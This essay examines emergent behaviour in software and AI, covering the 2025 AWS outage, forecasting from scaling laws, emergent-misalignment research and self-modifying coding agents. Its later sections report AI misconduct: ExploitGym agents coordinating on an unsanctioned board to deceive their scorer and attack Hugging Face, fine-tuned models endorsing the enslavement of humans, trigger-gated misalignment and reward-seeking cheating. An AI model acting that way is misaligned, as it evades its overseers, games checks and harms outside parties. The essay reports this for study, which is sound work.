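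Not everyone thinks such cases deserve their own name. In *11/3 Reviews*, Gomez (2009), reviewing Mogul's paper for a Brown University seminar, objected that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, whereas software has an author who generally does have one, so software that its author fails to predict is just buggy. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, says such failures are probably merely unexpected rather than emergent, though it may help to treat them as different in kind when the system is complicated enough.

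Gomez seems right about a program that one person wrote. The argument is weaker for a large service that many teams build over many years, because no single team sees the whole system. Rushby also notes that Mogul's examples are mostly systems that became slow or unfair rather than failing outright. In a more recent case, the system did fail outright, and the company that ran it has published the details.

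### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces an outage that began in its Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted fourteen and a half hours. Among other effects, the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

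It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), and gets the numerical addresses of machines to contact. AWS automatically updates DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of directory records. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should be listed and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate places, so that if one fails the others can carry on.

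On the night of the outage, this happened:

1. One Enactor took a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and began working through the records. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every record.
3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
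4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. The check it had made at the start was now badly out of date, and it made no second check.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the plan in use. The main address now led to no machines at all.

The missing plan also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automatic repair AWS had counted on could not start. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

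This first stage looks like a bug, and AWS calls it a latent defect. The check was meant to stop old plans from replacing new ones, and it would have done so if the Enactor had repeated it when writing a plan. But the defect did no harm until a slow Enactor, a fast one and a clean-up overlapped in a particular order, so a test of one Enactor alone would not have revealed it.

The failure that followed is harder to call a bug. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each of its physical machines, and manager programs renew the leases by checking every machine every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and leases began to expire. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue.

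Suppose, for illustration, that a manager handles 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 300 machines in three minutes, but if 5,000 are waiting, most attempts expire before their turn, rejoin the queue and expire again. The manager is fully busy but makes almost no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. From 4:14 a.m., engineers emptied the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected managers. By 5:28, every machine had a lease again.

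The backlog then delayed network settings, so new virtual servers started before their settings had reached them. A separate system that checks the health of servers could not reach them. It removed working equipment from service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed even more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched the safeguard off, and the connection errors stopped.

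DynamoDB recovered within three hours, so most of the outage came after its original cause was gone. The general limits on prediction did not make this inevitable. AWS did not need a prediction method that works for all programs. It could have tested how its systems handled a mass expiry of leases, as it now plans to, but someone would first have had to think of that case among all the other combinations of failures. Several of the changes AWS announced do not depend on such foresight. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, whatever the reason for the failures.

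### When the rules change too

An Enactor followed the same rules during the outage as before it. Second-order emergence in the functional sense need not change the rules either. Steels could average the crumb trail's performance over 50 runs and expect a similar average from the next 50.

In the evolutionary sense, a forecast has more to get right. With fixed rules, one has to predict only the states:

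next state = *F*(state)

If what the system does also changes its rules, one has to predict those as well:

next state = *F*ₜ(state)
next rules = *G*(*F*ₜ, state)

*F*ₜ is the set of rules at time *t*, and *G* is the way they change. A mistake about the state can now cause a mistake about the rules, which introduces errors into every later step.

Second-order emergence adds no new kind of impossibility in principle, because one can treat the rules as part of the state, and the combined system then has a fixed rule. Tierra is an ordinary program, and running it twice with the same random numbers gives the same parasites. But second-order emergence can undermine the less demanding kinds of forecast that the other obstacles leave open. Averages from past runs describe behaviour under the old rules, and a coarse description may stop working when the components begin to respond to something it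 leaves out.

Forecasters have the most trouble knowing which types of behaviour could appear. Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* suggests that people can roughly predict which types of emergent behaviour a system will show, but not exactly when. This is reasonable if the list of types stays the same, but in Tierra it grew. Before parasites appeared, nobody could have used records of earlier programs to estimate how common hyper-parasites would be, because those records contained nothing for a hyper-parasite to exploit.

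In the design that Stepney and Hoverd propose, *G* can change too. They mention Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move, and players may even change the rule that they must obey the rules. Predicting who will win would require predicting what will count as winning by then. Peter Suber, who discusses the game in a study of self-amendment in law, asks whether players could make some rules permanently unchangeable and still keep the power to amend the rest.

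In Tierra, mutations could not alter the simulated computer, so the rules it enforced stayed fixed. The programs never outgrew the memory Ray gave them, and none wrote to memory allocated to another. Someone could have predicted both limits without foreseeing that parasites would evolve.

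## How well can the abilities and conduct of trained AI models be predicted?

Before training a language model, developers can usually forecast how well it will predict text. They have more trouble forecasting its abilities, and the most trouble forecasting its conduct. Both are examples of first-order emergence when nobody asked for them.

### What scaling laws predict

Language models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, *pretraining*. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers average this over a large amount of text that the model did not train on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and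 a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the resources that go into training. As Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), the loss falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute (the amount of calculation). In the simplest version,

*L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are numbers that developers fit to small models. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89, an 11% cut, and another tenfold increase cuts it by 11% again. Such forecasts can reach a long way. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

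But the loss is an average over all tokens, so even a perfect forecast of it would not show whether the next model could do something specific, such as add. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 5% to 90%. The model has gone from being unable to add to being quite good at it, and its loss on those tokens has fallen from 3.0 to 0.1, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.003.

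### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models. The typical graph showed models performing no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, some translation and specialised coding tasks among the examples.

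Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Take a question whose answer is ten tokens long, and give credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power:

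| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A large improvement in the underlying skill, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises the score by only 11 points, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 55. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, the weakest of these models has about an 82% chance of getting none right, so it would probably score zero and seem to lack the ability.

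Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 90% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit for an answer. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

### Why useful abilities are still hard to forecast

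The reply explains many of the graphs, but it is of limited help to forecasters because people often care about the all-or-nothing measure. A program that is 90% correct may not run at all, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure of interest is discontinuous in many practical and policy settings.

Some jumps also remain when researchers switch to a continuous measure. Snell and colleagues found this on two standard multiple-choice benchmarks, which they scored by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

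*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth curve can also mislead, using the example of the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that critics of emergent abilities had used. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its confidence in option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that also ignores the question but gives every option 25% always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. This is twice as good, although neither model has learned anything about which answer is right. A steady improvement in the Brier score could therefore come partly from models learning to hedge, with the real ability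 arriving later and more abruptly.

Even with a good smooth measure, small forecast errors can make a large difference to the predicted success rate on whole answers. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get each token right 95% of the time, give or take three percentage points. The predicted success rate is then between 43% and 82% for a ten-token answer, and between 0.02% and 13% for a hundred-token answer. In the hundred-token case, the developer may not know whether the ability will be too rare to notice or common enough for somebody to exploit by trying repeatedly.

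Such predictions also depend on choosing the right thing to measure. After OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, along with what some of the models could do, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His claim is hard to verify, but I know of no published forecast of that kind.

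### Forecasting from weaker models

Snell and colleagues studied how early developers can predict a particular ability when they know what to look for. They worked on the hardest version of the problem, in which every existing model still does no better than chance at the task. They *fine-tuned* weak models, which means they trained them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets a model begin to succeed at the task while it is still too weak to succeed from a few examples in its prompt, which gives developers an early look at the ability.

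They describe a model's score on a task as

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the model starts to beat guessing, and *A* is how fast it improves after that. With made-up values of *B* = 25%, *E* = 1.8 and *A* = 50 points, models with losses of 2.5 and 1.9 both score 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.6 scores 35%. The scores of the first two models are not enough to work out *E*.

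Fine-tuning moves *E* towards weaker models, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵅ + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted numbers. They then followed the curve back down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave a predicted threshold for ordinary models.

They tried this on four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and grammar, where larger open models had already shown the jump. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In the best cases, they could predict the jump using models trained with a quarter of the compute it required. This is useful but gives little warning, since leading developers were then increasing their training compute four- or fivefold every year. The method also needs correct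 examples of the task, often a few hundred, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

Forecasts work over longer ranges once models have begun to succeed at a task. The GPT-4 report describes how the model's success on a set of programming problems was predicted from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but these smaller models could already solve some of the problems occasionally. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used dates instead of compute. They projected how a general rating of models would rise over time and converted the rating into benchmark scores. In February 2025 they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best reported score by then was about 81%. The forecast was good for one made almost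 a year ahead, though agents could already solve more than half of the tasks when it was made.

### Whether "emergence" is the right word

Wei and colleagues compare separate models of different sizes, whereas this report has so far used "emergent behaviour" to mean behaviour that arises among the parts of one system. Their usage is closest to Cariani's, with an extrapolation from smaller models serving as the observer's model.

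In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell object to this use of "emergence". They argue that researchers who study complex systems use the word when a system acquires a new and simpler level of description, as when air is described by its pressure instead of the paths of individual molecules. A surprising test score is not evidence of such a level, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find one. The three also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with solving more problems with fewer resources. A model could gain many abilities without gaining intelligence in that sense.

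Other proposals redefine the word "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports one based on a model's loss instead of its size, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The same review reports an argument that the abilities are "not truly emergent" because they come from models' memory, their knowledge of language and their skill at following examples in the prompt. This argument seems mostly to raise the same question about the skill at following examples, since nobody wrote that into the models either.

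Krakauer and colleagues are probably right about the word "emergence", but a developer who calls an ability something else still does not know when it will appear.

### A break in the loss trend

Until recently, the loss seemed to be the dependable part of a forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's figures. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

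METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the first line from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but the second line gives 0.12. That error is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

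This does not refute scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute, while METR's lines relate loss to the date. Developers can move faster along the same curve by spending more, or move to a better curve by improving their methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up quickly. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test text was small.

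The comparison with Anthropic, another leading AI company, gives some support to the catching-up explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that the loss of Anthropic's models also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll also reports that OpenAI's acceleration could be anywhere from four to ten times, depending on the fit.

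The bend's implications for abilities are less clear than its size suggests. Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many benchmark results, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up earlier, on three of four measures, around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, despite large gains in what the models could do.

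One reason is that the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later stage. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as capability at the leading edge of those models. If this result also holds for companies' private models, which Ivanov does not assume, a forecaster who knew the future loss exactly would still miss about half of the progress.

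METR researchers have since proposed that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that OpenAI's models got better at this in some years, while their loss fell in others. That would explain why the trends in the two kinds of measure bend at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which its researchers proposed after the data were available.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

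METR's other test of extrapolation measures something closer to useful work. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR then found a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

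The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 47. The reported figure is between the two, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. Even when a trend really is exponential, forecasts less than two years ahead can differ widely depending on which recent period one extrapolates from.

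In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. A few weeks later, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. METR's 27 hours is closer to the original forecast. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence for such a large revision. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. The newer tasks may be harder in ways that their length does not capture, so it is too soon to say which forecast was better.

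Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. It seems reasonable to trust the doubling time more than the horizons.

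Even a good forecast of the horizon would mostly cover tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from real research work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, but a gap this large is a serious problem for anyone who reads the trend as a forecast about jobs or research.

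### Narrow training that changed general conduct

Forecasting conduct is easiest when developers know which behaviour they are worried about. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic made such forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Each query has some probability, usually tiny, of producing a given harmful output, and the largest probability in a sample of queries rises predictably as the sample grows. From a small test, they could forecast that largest probability for samples up to a thousand times the size. A developer could use this method to estimate whether a behaviour that never appeared in testing would appear after release.

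The method needs a named behaviour, though, and few people would have thought to name the best-known surprise in this area. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they expressed aims its developers and users would not want. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored.

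On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance, so the change was broad but far from constant. They also trained comparison models:

- **Secure code.** A model trained on safe answers to similar coding requests showed no such change.
- **Insecure code for a stated reason.** Another model trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples said they needed it for a computer security class. It gave almost no misaligned answers.
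- **Compliance with harmful requests.** A model trained to go along with harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.

The security class is the most informative comparison because the code was identical, but supplying it was not a kind of betrayal. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would betray a user this way, and to have applied it in other situations.

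Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, so the model would have seemed normal to a tester who did not know about the marker.

Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, according to Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the effect with other narrow material, including bad medical advice, and in models with only half a billion adjustable numbers.

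Later work has partly explained this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after the narrow training and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its pretraining text, and the easiest way for further training to make sabotaged code more likely is to favour the kind of speaker who would write it. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse most of the change.

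In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in more realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other settings. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the misalignment from spreading, which fits the security class comparison well.

Early evidence suggests that researchers can predict where emergent misalignment will show up. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow training. They could use these recordings to predict which questions would later get more or less aligned answers. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model could use this method to decide where to test most carefully, but only if they already suspected that training on one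 subject might change the model's answers on others.

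## Do today's AI systems build on their own emergent behaviour?

Some AI systems do build on their own emergent behaviour, but so far only within setups that people created. Most of the cases below pass the first two steps of the three-step test, because nobody specified the behaviour and the system makes some use of it. The third step, whether that use changes what the system can become, depends largely on what the system can keep. A group of models may keep only a few remembered moves, while a program that edits itself keeps new code, and training changes a model's weights.

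### Conventions among copies of a model

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether groups of language models settle on shared conventions. It uses the naming game, which goes back to work by Steels in the 1990s. A group has 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five games and is told to maximise its own points. It isn't told about a group, and it gets no reward for agreement across the group.

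Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so on average each scores

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points

per game. Once everyone uses the same letter, each game earns 100. All four models in the experiment (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached that point, and all but the oldest did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed.

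The agreement isn't very surprising, because a simple mathematical model of the game, with no language in it, also predicts it. It is harder to explain which letters won. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents preferred from the start. But when the list had ten letters and no A, individual agents running Claude or the oldest Llama showed no measurable preference, yet their groups still favoured some letters over others. The order of the list cannot be the reason, since the experimenters shuffled it for every agent in every game.

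Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 48.7% in its second, both consistent with chance. By the third game the figure was 56.3%. This increase came from how the model responded to its own history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A small bias like this grows because M then wins more games, and agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just won.

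The shared letter is emergent in the functional sense, because nobody chose it and it takes the agents from losing points to winning every game. The bias towards M is only first-order, since a group that settled on Q would score just as well.

Neither gets past the third step. The models are the same at the end as at the start, and agreement makes further change less likely, because an agent whose remembered games all succeeded rarely tries another letter. Ashery and colleagues measured how firmly groups held to a convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people had found about 25%. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without added agents. So one convention can replace another,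 but there is no sign that having a convention helps a group develop anything else.

The experiment's design seems to explain the agreement, since the game rewarded agreement and all the players were copies of one model. It explains the bias less convincingly, because nobody rewarded the bias and a test of a single agent with an empty memory would have missed it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

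Agents that can write to each other freely have much more to build on than five remembered games. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

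Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by accident. One of them set up the main board, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. On the first evening, many of the messages were questions and requests for help. Over the following days, dozens or hundreds of agents at a time worked together on projects to deceive the program that scored the test.

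One agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also adopted common terms for managing their projects, such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the rest. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and it seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

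People had specified only the goal of passing the test, not any of this coordination, and the board went against what OpenAI intended.

The coordination let the agents do more than they could separately, which is enough for the functional sense. It is less clear that it was useful to them, because many of the projects were attempts to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Within hours, the agents had found a simpler way to cheat that would have worked, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would catch it. This mistake spread to other agents through the board and shaped days of joint work.

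At the third step, crumbs could only affect where a robot walked, whereas a message on the board could give an agent a method it had not thought of or a job that had not existed the day before. New agents started from what earlier agents had learned. This resembles Tierra, where each new relationship between programs made others possible. It is also second-order emergence in Gilbert's sense, because the agents recognised that they were a group and discussed how to organise it.

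While the board was active, the answer at the third step was probably "yes". However, the changes were all in the messages, and the models' weights stayed the same. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. For the behaviour to carry over to later models, training would have to reinforce it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. METR's own investigation could not answer this because OpenAI had excluded earlier training incidents from its scope.

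It's also possible that the teamwork didn't emerge from the agents' interactions. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people run projects, so the agents may have applied what they already knew about owners and assignments once they could communicate. This plausibly explains their methods, but it explains the attack less well, because the first messages on the board were requests for help with a task and had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

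The evidence also has gaps. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, so we can't compare how far they got with how far isolated agents got. Its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. According to the same discussion, one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part, so not every agent that found the board joined the attack.

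### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It would make a change only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning its average success by a measure its designers chose. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that nobody had a feasible version until capable language-model agents arrived, and that the later designs test changes instead of proving that they will help.

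The best known of these designs is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It begins with one simple agent for programming tasks and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of all those kept so far.
2. Have that agent modify its own code to produce a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
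4. Add it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent, and otherwise discard it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a mediocre agent may have an excellent descendant. Over one run, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

People designed the loop, including how to maintain the archive, how to choose parents and what to test, and the program could not change any of this. The program wrote the improvements itself, including better tools for editing files, ways to handle long inputs, and a step that reviews an agent's work before it is final. In this respect the program goes further than Porter and Rodrigues Filho's web server, which could not write new modules.

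The improvements clearly pass the second step, since the scores rose, but whether they pass the first is more debatable. The agents were instructed to make themselves better at coding, and a sceptic would say that a program able to write code was just following instructions when it improved its editing tools. People specified the result but left the method open, as they do in reinforcement learning, so it seems fair to call the particular tools unspecified. They are still a less striking case of emergence than the parasites in Tierra, because a language model wrote each tool for a purpose.

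This case is strongest on the third step. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with the original agent making every modification, and scores rose less. This is close to the comparison needed to answer the third question, because the two versions differed in whether earlier improvements could help produce later ones. Such runs are too expensive to repeat often, so I would treat the result as moderate evidence for a "yes".

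The underlying language model never changed, however, which presumably limits how far the process can go. *Darwin Godel Machine* defines self-improvement as a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should get better at improving itself. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because repairing other people's software is a different job from redesigning an agent.

A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine is an attempt to measure the difference. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its search is guided by *clade-level metaproductivity*, where a clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants average 42%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 50%. B is the better ancestor, even though A solves more tasks itself. Measuring descendants comes very close to answering the third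 question with a number.

Other successors loosen different parts of the design. Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience across lines of descent, which the original kept separate. Hyperagents, also from 2026, goes furthest by letting the program edit the procedure that produces the edits. Stepney and Hoverd had proposed this change to *G*, the way the rules themselves change. People still choose the tasks, the scores and the underlying model, so the description of such systems in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* as "fully open-ended" is too generous.

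### How a trait can reinforce itself in training

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and a trait that helps to produce high scores tends to become more common whether or not the developers wanted it. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for this process, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and they checked it against several kinds of training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as trying to work out what earns reward.

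A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how a trait can affect its own reinforcement. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts show some trait, that those attempts succeed at a rate *a*, and that the others succeed at a rate *b*. If each round of training makes the model's next attempts resemble its successful ones, then

new *p* = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose the trait is that the model thinks about how somebody will grade its answer. At first, 10% of attempts have this trait. The success rate of attempts without it stays at 50%.

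| Success rate with the trait | Start | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 10% | 16% | 25% | 41% |
| Always 45% | 10% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 45% at first, rising 5 points a round | 10% | 9.9% | 19% | 64% |

The first two rows show ordinary selection, in which a helpful trait spreads and a harmful one fades. In the last row, thinking about the grading leads the model to try approaches it otherwise wouldn't, and training keeps the ones that work. The trait starts as a handicap but becomes dominant because it improves its own results. A developer who checked after three rounds would have seen it become slightly rarer.

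This last possibility comes from a comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy model of when reward-seeking should appear. The comment suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could lead a model to effective strategies even if the reasoning doesn't help at first.

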